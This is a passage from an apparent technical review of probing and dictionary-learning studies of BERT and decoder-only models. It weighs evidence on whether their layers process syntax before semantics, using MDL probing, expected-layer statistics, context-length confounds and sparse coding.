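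The assumption is mild for real numbers of unlimited precision, which is how Pimentel and colleagues treat the vectors. Their own experimental results are far from the theorem. They trained deep MLP probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages, keeping the best of 50 for each estimate, and compared them with probes on fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. A perfect probe could never do worse with BERT, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Yet on part of speech, BERT did better in only five languages. Its largest lead was 0.27 bits in Korean, or 8.8% of the total uncertainty, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits behind. On dependency labels, BERT did better in all eleven languages, with its largest lead, 12.2%, in English.

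Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor test of what context adds, since most words are hardly ambiguous. A probe's high score on BERT's embeddings alone supports this. They also accept the obvious reply to their theorem, that BERT makes the information easier to extract. They wanted a rigorous definition of ease but did not offer one. Counting a probe's layers would not measure ease, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough.

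### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed such a measure a few weeks earlier in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With 45 possible tags and no model, each label takes $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits. With a probe, each label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label, so a label takes almost no bits when $p$ is close to 1. However, Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey it.

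Voita and Titov charge for the probe in two ways. In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model. Both sides train the same probe on them and use it to send the labels up to 0.2%, then retrain and continue to 0.4%, and so on until Bob has everything:

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

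$K$ is the number of possible labels, $B$ is the number of blocks, and $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block. A probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$ assigns probability $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ to the correct label $y_j$ given the vector $x_j$. If the vectors make the labels easy to learn, the probe becomes accurate after few examples, and the later blocks take few bits to send. The variational code instead sends the probe's weights explicitly. A weight that needs little precision takes few bits, and training removes units that save fewer bits than they take.

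The method separates real tags from random ones in cases where accuracy does not. The table shows results for an MLP probe with two hidden layers on ELMo, with the real task before the slash and the control task after it.

| Layer | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
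| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags takes far more bits. The variational code also produces smaller probes for real tags, with 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, compared with 137 to 481 for random tags. Code length also depends less on the random seed than accuracy does. With one seed the accuracies at layers 1 and 2 were 97.48 and 97.31, and with another they were 97.38 and 97.48, which reverses the ranking. The layers' code lengths stayed well apart across all five seeds.

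By code length, part of speech is easiest to extract at ELMo's first contextual layer. With the same model and corpus, Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is the gap in accuracy between real and random tags, is highest at the second. The results are compatible, because the gap in code length is also widest at the second layer. Which layer "best represents" part of speech therefore depends on whether one discounts the ease of identifying the word, which can't be decided from the data.

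Voita and Titov also ran both codes on seven of the eight edge-probing tasks. With the variational code, all seven, including coreference, have shorter code lengths at ELMo's layer 1 than at layer 2. With the online code, entities and relations have shorter code lengths at layer 2, but only by 1 and 0.2 kilobits. Coreference is the least clear case. Context reduces its online code length from 60 to 51 kilobits, compared with 462 to 192 for part of speech, and its variational code length is slightly longer with ELMo's trained second layer (56.8) than with an untrained one (54.3). These results don't resemble a pipeline, but a model with two contextual layers could hardly show five stages. A fair test would need the same codes on all 24 layers of BERT-large.

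### How even gains come to look late

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found no conclusive support in either of the original papers for a pipeline-like separation. They ranked the eight edge-probing tasks from part of speech to relations and correlated the ranks with three statistics that Tenney and colleagues had published for BERT-large.

| Statistic of a task | Correlation with pipeline rank ($r$) | $p$ |
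|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity of the mixing weights | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Divergence of the differential scores from uniform | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The expected layer follows the pipeline closely. So does the divergence, which ignores depth and only measures how unevenly the gains are distributed over the layers. Tasks that come later in the pipeline have more even gains, and evenness alone is enough to raise the expected layer. If each of 24 layers adds the same amount, the expected layer is

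$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 24}{24} = 12.5,$$

although nothing in particular happens in the middle of the model. For a mixed case, suppose that a share $c$ of a task's total gain comes at layer 2 and the rest is spread evenly over all 24 layers. The expected layer is then $2c + 12.5(1-c)$.

| Share of the gain at layer 2 | Expected layer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.1 |
| 50% | 7.25 |
| 20% | 10.4 |

All three invented tasks have their largest gain at layer 2, so the expected layer ranks them only by how widely the rest of their gain is spread across the layers. BERT's real tasks show a somewhat similar pattern. Niu and colleagues point out that the differential score of every task peaks within the first four layers, and that six of the eight peak in the first. They conclude that the data fit another description equally well, in which syntactic and semantic information may run through the layers in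 parallel, with the semantic information more evenly distributed.

Tenney and colleagues had reported that semantic information is spread across the network, so the disagreement is about what that spread implies. An even spread means that a probe limited to the lower layers misses more of the available gain. With perfectly even gains, a probe with access to the first six layers gets a quarter of the total. For this kind of probe, then, coreference does become recoverable later on average. The expected layer doesn't support the stronger reading, that BERT completes syntactic processing in one range of layers before it processes coreference in a higher one.

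Spread affects the mixing weights in the opposite direction. Uniform weights have their centre of gravity at layer 12, below the midpoint (14.5) of the range where the weights for many tasks concentrate, so a diffuse task tends to look earlier than a concentrated one. Niu and colleagues put proto-roles and relations, whose weights are nearly uniform, at the end of their ranking. This placement alone would weaken the correlation of 0.319. Tenney and colleagues never gave either task a place in the sequence, so the low correlation is weaker evidence against their order than it appears. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that the mixing weights come only from the training data and don't measure a layer's importance for new examples.

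Niu and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't average layer numbers. For each task, they ranked the 24 differential scores and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking follows the order of the layers. Tau is 1 when the gains shrink steadily from the bottom layer to the top, and it should be low for a deep task. It is positive for all eight tasks, ranging from 0.659 for part of speech to 0.261 for relations. Its correlation with pipeline rank is −0.793 (p = 0.02), but that figure includes proto-roles and relations. For the five tasks in the published sequence, the correlation is about −0.70, which is far from significant with so few points (p ≈ 0.19), and coreference (0.428) is marginally shallower than constituents (0.413).

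One of their objections is mistaken. They write that the differential scores are learned and so are not the actual differences in F1 between layers. Tenney and colleagues define them as exactly that, the score of one trained probe minus the score of another, and Niu and colleagues give the same formula earlier in their paper. Training sets the mixing weights, not the differential scores. They are right, however, that each difference contains the chance variation of two separate training runs. Rearranging the definition shows how much this matters. If $S_\ell$ is the score of the probe that has access to layers 0 to $\ell$, then

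$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{S_L - S_\ell}{S_L - S_0}.$$

Each term is the share of the total gain that a probe with access to layers 0 to $\ell$ still lacks. An error in one intermediate score changes one term, but an error in the final score $S_L$ changes nearly all of them. If the final score is half a point too high, a task with an expected layer of 12 moves up by about one layer when context adds 6.2 points, as it does for proto-roles, and by about 0.4 layers when it adds 15.7, as it does for coreference. Noise of that size could swap two neighbouring tasks, but it would not produce a correlation of 0.933.

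Niu and colleagues also call it a fallacy to weight each layer's gain by its layer number, because layer numbers only indicate an order. This seems too strict. A layer number counts the rounds of attention and feed-forward processing a vector has been through, so an average of layer numbers is meaningful. But the count doesn't measure how much each round changes the vector.

### Surface, syntax and meaning in the sentence tasks

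Jawahar and colleagues proposed a hierarchy from surface properties through syntax to meaning, and the probe scores support the boundary between surface and syntax more strongly than the one between syntax and meaning. Niu and colleagues assigned the surface tasks to level 1, the syntactic tasks to level 2 and the semantic tasks to level 3, then compared these levels with the layer where each task scores best. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on the number of task pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, corrected for ties. Tau is 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. When they assigned each task to a different layer to maximize combined accuracy, the two values fell to 0.455 and 0.049.

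The lower boundary is therefore well supported. The two surface tasks peak at lower layers than the other eight tasks. Ten tasks make 45 possible pairs, so chance would put this pair lowest about 2% of the time. This result supports Jawahar and colleagues' hierarchy but doesn't bear on the sequence from part of speech to coreference, because the edge-probing suite contains no surface tasks. Part of speech may partly count as one, since so much of it depends on the word alone.

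The boundary between syntax and meaning depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic. A reviewer objected that tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed in a footnote but kept the original labels in their test. Moving those three tasks to the syntactic group raises tau for the eight tasks from 0.269 to about 0.60, as high as the value for the whole hierarchy. However, that leaves only two semantic tasks, detecting a replaced word and detecting swapped clauses. Three of the 28 possible pairs from the eight tasks would fit at least as well, so a pair chosen at random would do so about 11% of the time.

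The best layer can also depend on small differences in score. On tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differ by at most 0.3 points, so a small fluctuation could move the peak from the middle of the model to near the top.

### GridLoc

Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc to avoid relying on peak scores. Its weights show which layers and token positions in BERT it uses. GridLoc computes these weights anew for each sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues learned one fixed set of layer weights per task.

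1. At each layer, a recurrent network reads the vectors of all the tokens and gives each token a weight. The weighted sum is one vector for that layer.
2. A second set of weights combines the vectors of all the layers into one.
3. An MLP predicts the label from the result.

GridLoc was trained on the ten sentence tasks with BERT-base, using 20 random seeds and saving the probe after each of 30 rounds of training, which gives 600 observations per task. Kendall's tau between a task's level (surface, syntactic or semantic) and the layer with the highest weight is 0.503 across all ten tasks, but 0.134 without the surface tasks. The results again separate the surface tasks from the others, but they barely separate syntax from semantics.

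The agreement with the earlier test is weaker evidence than it would be with 600 independent observations. The observations come from only ten tasks, with the same disputed labels. Successive states of a probe are similar, and the count includes early rounds, even though the weights don't settle until about round 15 in the example that Niu and colleagues show. They also argue that the weights escape overfitting because they are not what training optimises, but training adjusts them to reduce the same prediction error, and the outcome varies with the seed. For the task on disturbed word order, the highest-weighted layer varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 under one seed and 0.78 under another.

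Token positions were much more stable than layers. GridLoc puts its weight on the verb or the word piece with the ending for tense, on the subject for subject number, and on the conjunction for swapped clauses, usually at every layer. The exception is syntax tree depth, for which the probe puts its weight on different kinds of words at different layers, with prepositions at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that part of speech, a single level of the pipeline, occupies several layers. But the weights only show which words help estimate tree depth at each layer, and a preposition could be useful at layer 3 for reasons other than its part of speech.

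The best support for syntax before meaning comes from a method that does not predict labels. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors that ordinary sentences produce at each layer, then measured how improbable an anomalous sentence's vectors are under it. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, grammatical errors generally make the vectors improbable at an earlier layer than semantic anomalies do, and violations of common sense have no such effect at any layer. Because the method uses no probe, the result cannot come from a probe memorising words or exploiting shortcuts. However, word rarity is a confound, since it largely determines improbability in the lower layers. The method also measures only the layer at which an odd sentence begins to look odd, which gives little evidence about semantic roles or coreference.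 It therefore remains unclear whether BERT's layers handle syntax before meaning, and the answer may differ between kinds of meaning.

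## Does the order hold for other datasets, languages and model types?

In Jawahar and colleagues' subject-verb agreement test, performance on easy sentences improved mostly in BERT's lower layers, and performance on hard ones improved mostly in higher layers. The edge-probing datasets also differ in how hard their examples are, so part of the pipeline order could come from the datasets rather than from BERT. The order could also be specific to English or to encoder models.

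### Context length

Slobodkin and colleagues examined one source of difficulty, context length, which they define as the minimum number of tokens a model must process to make the prediction. They approximate it by the distance from the first to the last token of the labelled spans. This is the length of the name for a named entity, while for coreference it runs from one expression to the other, such as from "Disney" to "it".

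Context length can act as a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. If longer examples need more layers and one task's dataset has more long examples than another's, that task will have a higher expected layer, even if BERT resolves both tasks at the same depth for any given length.

Suppose task X has an expected layer of 3 and task Y of 4 at short context lengths, while X has 7 and Y has 8 at long ones. Suppose also that context adds the same number of points to short and long examples. The expected layer for a mixed test set is then the average of the short and long values, weighted by the share of each.

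| Long examples in X | Long examples in Y | Expected layer of X | Expected layer of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 80% | 3.8 | 7.2 |

X comes one layer before Y at either length, but in the second row it comes 1.4 layers after Y. Nothing about the model has changed. If context helps some lengths more than others, those lengths also count for more:

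$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_c p_c\, G_c\, E_c}{\sum_c p_c\, G_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of examples with context length $c$, $G_c$ is the total gain from context at that length, and $E_c$ is the expected layer there. (The formula is exact for accuracy and approximate for F1.)

Slobodkin and colleagues probed BERT-base on all the edge-probing tasks except part of speech. They trained each probe on its full dataset, then computed the expected layer separately for test examples grouped by length (0–2 tokens, 3–5 tokens and so on). The expected layer was higher for longer examples in dependencies, semantic roles, relations and coreference.

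Slobodkin and colleagues also found real pairs that behave like X and Y. In every length range, named entities have a higher expected layer than dependencies. Yet if all the entities are 3–5 tokens long and all the dependencies at least 9, dependencies come out higher. Semantic roles and constituents can swap in the same way. Slobodkin and colleagues present these cases as a reason to doubt the pipeline, and the cases do show that a raw expected layer is unreliable. But unequal lengths can hide a pipeline order as well as create one, and in both pairs the order at matched lengths is the one that Tenney and colleagues published, with dependencies before entities and constituents before semantic roles.

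For a fairer comparison of two tasks, Slobodkin and colleagues impose the length distribution of one task on both and average the difference, which statisticians call the natural direct effect:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \left(\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - \bar{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1]\right) P(c \mid t_1).$$

For X and Y, this gives one layer, whichever distribution is used. With BERT, the correction changed the gap between one pair of tasks by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times as wide, and shrank the gap between another pair by 86%. It also reversed the order of some pairs.

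When Slobodkin and colleagues let the mix of example lengths vary freely for each task, they obtained 196 different rankings of the seven tasks from a single BERT. This is only limited evidence against the pipeline, because 196 is about 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, and some of the 196 require extreme test sets, with only long examples for one task and only short ones for another. Their example ranking is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference, proto-roles. It keeps parsing, semantic roles and coreference in the published order but puts entities after semantic roles instead of before them.

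Their measure of context is also crude. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" is one word long, but identifying it as a team requires the rest of the sentence. By this measure, nearly all part-of-speech examples have the same context length, so the method can't test the first stage of the pipeline.

### Dutch and multilingual BERT

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim applied edge probing to Dutch text. They compared BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, with multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both models have 12 layers. They probed for part of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference.

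They report that BERTje encodes the tasks in an order similar to the English one, but their test leaves out constituents and semantic roles. They also describe the English order as having entities before dependencies, whereas the published abstract of Tenney and colleagues puts dependencies first. The entity results could hardly settle the matter, because accuracy stayed between 97.9% and 99.1%, which leaves at most 1.2 points of improvement across the layers.

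The mixing weights peak between layers 5 and 9, and for each dataset the peak comes earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT may have to start turning general representations back into particular word pieces earlier because it has many languages and a large vocabulary. That explanation is untested, but the shift matters for any comparison by layer, because the two models have the same depth and were tested with the same probe on the same sentences, yet peak at different layers.

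The source of the text made much less difference. For part of speech and dependencies, the weights were mostly the same on two datasets, one from Wikipedia and one from news. This is compatible with the findings on context length, since the datasets share a language and annotation scheme and probably have similar mixes of lengths.

Part-of-speech tagging looks less tidy when the tags are scored separately. De Vries and colleagues trained one probe on each layer of each model, including the embeddings, which makes 26 probes. All 26 were right on 85% of the test words. The remaining 1,720 words behave differently depending on their class:

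- Scores for closed classes, which are small sets of function words such as determiners, rise for about six layers and then stay level.
- Nouns and proper nouns are recognisable early and stay fairly stable.
- Verbs keep improving for more layers than nouns do.
- Adjectives and adverbs become harder to recognise in the later layers.

The probes' errors also change with depth. In the lower half of the models, the probes more often label verbs as determiners, and in the upper half they more often label nouns as adjectives. The label for a single word can also change more than once between layers. In one sentence, the BERTje probes label the Dutch conjunction "maar" ("but") as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 but not at layers 6 to 9. Some of this may be chance, because each layer's probe is trained separately. The differences between word classes are harder to dismiss as chance, and they mean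 a "best layer for part of speech" is an average over tags that peak at different depths.

### Decoder-only models

Nobody appears to have published a layer-by-layer run of the full edge-probing suite on a recent decoder-only model. Researchers still use its eight tasks, for instance in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025). The evidence about the layers of decoder-only models comes from narrower tests, mostly of word forms and syntax.

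In an early study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed seven Pythia models, which are decoder-only and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe used a handful of neurons, where a neuron is one number inside a feed-forward network, just after its nonlinearity. The labels included 16 parts of speech, 29 dependency relations and 22 morphological properties such as past tense, each turned into a yes-or-no question.

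Gurnee and colleagues concluded that neurons for higher-level linguistic and contextual properties lie mostly in the middle layers. In the largest model, which has 32 layers, a neuron in layer 8 is active on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions, and one in layer 9 is active on most verbs but not on passive ones. The study summarises only the best layer's score for each set of labels, so it can't show whether parts of speech come before dependencies. It also covers only the feed-forward networks, not the residual stream.

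*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) offers a more direct comparison because it uses the same probes on BERT and on recent models. It covers 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B. Linear classifiers predict a word's lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (which "walked" and "jumped" share) from the residual stream at the last piece of the word. The table gives their accuracy on English, in percent, at five relative depths.

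| Property | Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | BERT-base | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Inflection | GPT-2 small | 93.9 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
| Inflection | Gemma 2 2B | 93.6 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| Inflection | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Lexeme | BERT-base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Lexeme | GPT-2 small | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
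| Lexeme | Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Lexeme | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

For inflection, BERT-base and Llama differ by at most 2.2 points at any of these depths. Both make most of their improvement in the first quarter of the layers (86% of it in BERT-base and 92% in Llama). Llama, a modern decoder-only model, therefore shows an early gain much like the one Tenney and colleagues found for part of speech. However, the word alone is enough for more than 90% accuracy, which leaves little improvement to locate in particular layers. Decoder-only models lack right-hand context, but this hardly matters for this task.

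Accuracy on lexemes falls to 50.7% by the top layer of BERT-base, but only to 74.9% in Llama. The difference between encoder and decoder-only models can't fully explain this gap, because GPT-2 small is decoder-only and stays within 5.4 points of BERT-base throughout. Size is a more likely explanation. The vectors of BERT-base and GPT-2 small have 768 numbers, while those of Pythia 6.9B, which still reaches 77.2% at the top, have 4,096. A wider vector has room for more information and also gives a linear probe more weights to fit. But size can't fully explain the results either, because Goldfish, a decoder-only model with as many parameters as GPT-2 small, ends at 65.2%, and DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder model larger than BERT-large, ends at 30.9%.

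Li and Subramani also ran control tasks with random labels. For lexemes in BERT-base, the probe's selectivity, meaning how much better it does on the real labels than on random ones, is only 9 to 13 points, so the lexeme curve mostly reflects how easily a probe can identify the word. For inflection, the best layer depends on the measure, as it did for ELMo. Accuracy in BERT-base is highest halfway up the layers, but selectivity rises from 34.8 points to 60.9 at the top layer because the random labels become harder to learn. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy peaks a quarter of the way up and selectivity peaks halfway up.

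The pattern for inflection extends beyond English. Averaged over models, accuracy exceeds 90% at most depths in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and is between 80% and 90% in Turkish. Lexeme accuracy falls most steeply in Turkish, from about 95% to 25%.

The position of whole syntax trees in the layer order shifts more. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, used structural probes, which are linear maps fitted so that the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of steps between the words in the dependency tree. Linking the closest words then gives a predicted tree, scored by the share of its links that are correct. They measured this score at points throughout each model, in most cases after every attention and feed-forward step.

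GPT-2 again resembles BERT-base, with both scoring best at checkpoint 16 of 26, a little over 60% of the way up. GPT-J, a decoder-only model with 6 billion parameters, again differs, scoring best at checkpoint 8 of 29, less than 30% of the way up. One large model isn't enough to tell whether size explains the difference. The best checkpoint may also score only slightly higher than others far from it.

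Vigneaux and colleagues also found the effect of distance in all five models they tested. Accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of separation and then levels off. It is among the lowest for links between clauses, such as the link between "burned" and "forgot" in a sentence about cookies left in the oven. Ranking tasks by depth in a decoder-only model would therefore need the same control for context length as in BERT.

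Syntax can be easiest to recover at one depth and still be recoverable at others. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested 13 decoder-only models for an effect of clause structure that generative grammar predicts. The effect was statistically significant and in the predicted direction at 94% of layers in the median model and at 63% in the lowest, Gemma 3 1B. A second, smaller effect was more localised. Significance shows only that the structure is recoverable at a layer, and the effect there may still be weak.

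Summaries of this literature disagree more than the data do. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) says a consensus is emerging that language models process syntax first and semantics later, and reports partly confirming it. But the probing studies it lists include one by Niu and colleagues, who disputed that reading of BERT, and one by Li and Subramani, who tested neither sentence structure nor sentence meaning. Papers also draw different conclusions from the same study of GPT-2, by Linyang He and colleagues. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites it as evidence that grammatical features are spread through all the layers, while Li and Subramani cite it as evidence that GPT-2 captures syntax in the first third of its layers.

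### How much the model alone could change

If a dictionary trained on Llama or Gemma disagrees with the probing results on BERT, the change of model is a plausible cause for some properties but not for others. It is not plausible for inflection, because the same probe gives nearly the same curve in BERT-base and in Llama. If a dictionary had latents for inflection in only a narrow band of layers, the more likely reason would be the use of a dictionary instead of a probe. The same is probably true of part of speech, which depends on similar cues.

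The probing results already predict that a large recent model should have more information about individual words in its upper layers than BERT does, so a dictionary that finds many word-specific latents there would confirm a difference between the models. For syntax trees, the best depth differs between BERT-base and GPT-J by about a third of the network, so a change of model could explain even a large shift without any effect from the method. Small shifts mean little for any property, because changing only the mix of context lengths in BERT-base moved two tasks relative to each other by 1.24 layers, a tenth of the model's depth.

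Models also differ in ways that barely affect probes but might affect dictionaries. Li and Subramani found that a few directions account for nearly all the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. Probe accuracy on inflection still stays high in these middle layers. But a sparse autoencoder minimises squared error, so a few huge coordinates could dominate what it learns unless its training data are rescaled.

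Semantic roles and coreference have no such baseline. These are the upper stages of the pipeline, where the claim about BERT is most interesting. If a dictionary result from a decoder-only model contradicts that claim, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or the method until someone runs the edge probes on the same model.

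## What did a sparse dictionary trained on BERT itself find?

One way to separate the effect of the method from that of the model is to keep BERT and replace the probe with a dictionary, as Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) did with BERT-base in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. Tenney and colleagues had found the same general order of tasks in BERT-base as in BERT-large, so if the dictionary disagrees with the probes here, a change of model can't be the reason.

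Yun and colleagues argued that most probing tasks are too simple to show what a model can do, that they test only for structure linguists already know about, and that they make it hard to say where in the model something is learned.

### One dictionary for twelve layers

Sparse decompositions of word vectors are older than BERT. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) describes a way to turn ordinary word vectors into vectors with more than 90% zeros. Those word vectors were static, so a word had the same vector in every sentence. In an example from Yun and colleagues, the static vector for "apple" contains 0.16 of a "fruit" direction and 0.22 of a "mobile & IT" direction, among others. Inside BERT, the vector for "apple" could contain mostly one or the other, depending on the sentence.

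Yun and colleagues write each vector as

$$x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon, \qquad \alpha \ge 0,$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the directions, $\alpha$ holds the activations and $\epsilon$ is a small remainder. Their method, non-negative sparse coding, has no encoder. Training alternates between two steps.

1. Keep the directions fixed and search for the activations that minimise $\tfrac12\lVert x - \Phi\alpha\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1$ for each vector.
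2. Keep the activations fixed and adjust the directions to reduce the reconstruction error, without letting any direction become longer than 1. (Otherwise training could evade the penalty by using very long directions with tiny activations.)

An SAE has nearly the same objective, but its encoder computes the activations in one pass instead of searching for them. The search is slow, so training for 200,000 rounds on batches of 200 vectors took about two days on one graphics card.

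The second step also corrects for word frequency. Without a correction, "the" would influence the directions far more than "park" simply because it occurs more often. The formula in the paper puts the weights where the matrix dimensions don't match, but the stated aim, an equal contribution from every word, corresponds to

$$\min_\Phi \; \frac12 \sum_i \frac{1}{f(x_i)}\,\lVert x_i - \Phi\alpha_i\rVert_2^2,$$

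where $f(x_i)$ is the frequency of the word at $x_i$. If "the" occurs 50,000 times and "park" 50 times, each has a total weight of 1. This probably favours latents for particular content words and disfavours latents for articles and prepositions, which occur often but make up only a small part of the vocabulary.

Yun and colleagues used a single dictionary for all layers because they expected directions to persist in the residual stream. Latent 30 is therefore the same direction at every layer, and there is no need to match latents between layers. But if BERT's layer normalisation changes a property's direction, the dictionary could need several latents to represent that property at different layers. Each latent would then seem to appear and disappear even if the property were present throughout.

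### The importance score

To date a latent, Yun and colleagues take the 1,000 vectors at a layer on which it is most active and average its activations. For latent $c$ at layer $l$, this importance score is

$$I_c^{(l)} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{x \,\in\, X_c^{(l)}} \alpha_c(x),$$

where $X_c^{(l)}$ is the set of those 1,000 vectors. Plotted against depth, the score gives a curve, and its peak dates the latent. Latents that peak in the early layers usually correspond to one meaning of one word, and most of those that peak after layer 6 correspond to larger patterns. The paper plots 16 curves of each kind. The same score for single coordinates of BERT's vectors, without a dictionary, shows no such pattern.

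Yun and colleagues conclude from the fairly smooth curves that a strong feature from the early layers continues to the top with gradually less weight. The averages don't establish this, because the 1,000 strongest vectors can come from different tokens at each layer. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens at layer 3 only, on another 1,000 at layer 4 only, and on a third 1,000 at layer 5 only, with activations of 6, 8 and 6. Its curve rises and falls smoothly, even though the latent is never active on the same token at two layers.

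Something close to this happens in decoder-only models. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, which revived the shared dictionary in the form of an SAE, measures how widely a latent's activity is spread over the layers. The variance for a single token is only about 1–10% of the variance over all tokens. A latent is often active at just one layer for a given token, but the layer differs from token to token. BERT may behave differently, but its importance curves can't rule out the same pattern.

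The peak also marks the layer where a latent is strongest, not the layer where it first represents its pattern. The mixing weights and differential scores in edge probing differ in the same way.

### "Left" as a verb

Yun and colleagues follow latent 30 most closely. At layer 0 it activates most strongly on the word "left" in several senses, as in a man who left his family, the left wing of a party and a left hand. This mixture is unavoidable if layer 0 is the embedding, as is usual. At layer 2 most of the examples are about leaving, and at layer 4 all of them are, according to the paper.

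They checked this on the Brown corpus, where annotators have marked every word's part of speech. They collected the sentences with "left" and compared the latent's activation when the word is a verb with its activation when it isn't. The averages are the same at layer 0, differ at layer 2 and differ more at layer 4, where a single activation threshold separates the two groups almost completely. The table compares how well a logistic regression on this activation alone and two part-of-speech taggers identify whether "left" is a verb.

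| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT-base fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Latent 30 at layer 4, with logistic regression | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

The latent's lead of 0.2 points means little, although the paper describes the latent as better than two supervised classifiers. The logistic regression is supervised too, since it learns its threshold from the Brown labels, and it handles only one word, whereas the taggers must label every word.

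The result is still good evidence that BERT disambiguates "left" early. A classifier can't succeed here by memorising a tag for each word, as part-of-speech probes can, because every example is the same word. With only one input, it can also do little of the disambiguation itself. Tenney and colleagues, using cumulative probes, also found most of the gain for part of speech in the lower layers, so the two methods agree for "left".

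Yun and colleagues present this as word-sense disambiguation, but their test was about part of speech. The latent itself seems to follow part of speech more than sense. They explain it as "leaving, exiting", yet the examples at layer 4 include a man who "left everything to his son" and a government that had left thousands unemployed. In both, "left" is a verb but doesn't mean "exited".

Other word-level latents are less specific than their descriptions suggest. The paper says that its examples are all disambiguated into a single sense at layer 4. For "light", that sense is the natural agent that makes things visible, but the contexts include a light-brown Volkswagen, light horsemen and a light-industrial building. Of these latents, the paper checks only "left" against annotated text.

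### Patterns within a sentence

Most latents that peak after layer 6 activate on phrases or sentence patterns. For ten of them, Yun and colleagues looked at the 200 strongest activations at four layers and recorded the percentage that fit the pattern.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion in brackets, as in "60 inches (150 cm)" | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
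| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| Football season, as in "2005–06" | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| List of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting what a named critic or historian says | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Place in the US, as "city, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |
| Doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
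| Time span in years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| African name | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Eight of the ten patterns are above 90% by layer 6, and three are at 94% or more by layer 4. A peak after layer 6 therefore doesn't mean that BERT needs six layers to represent the pattern. The other two patterns depend on how the text in brackets relates to the text before it. Recognising "(150 cm)" as a conversion requires finding the same length just before the bracket, as well as a number and a unit inside it. This may be why these patterns take more layers, but two cases are too few to be sure.

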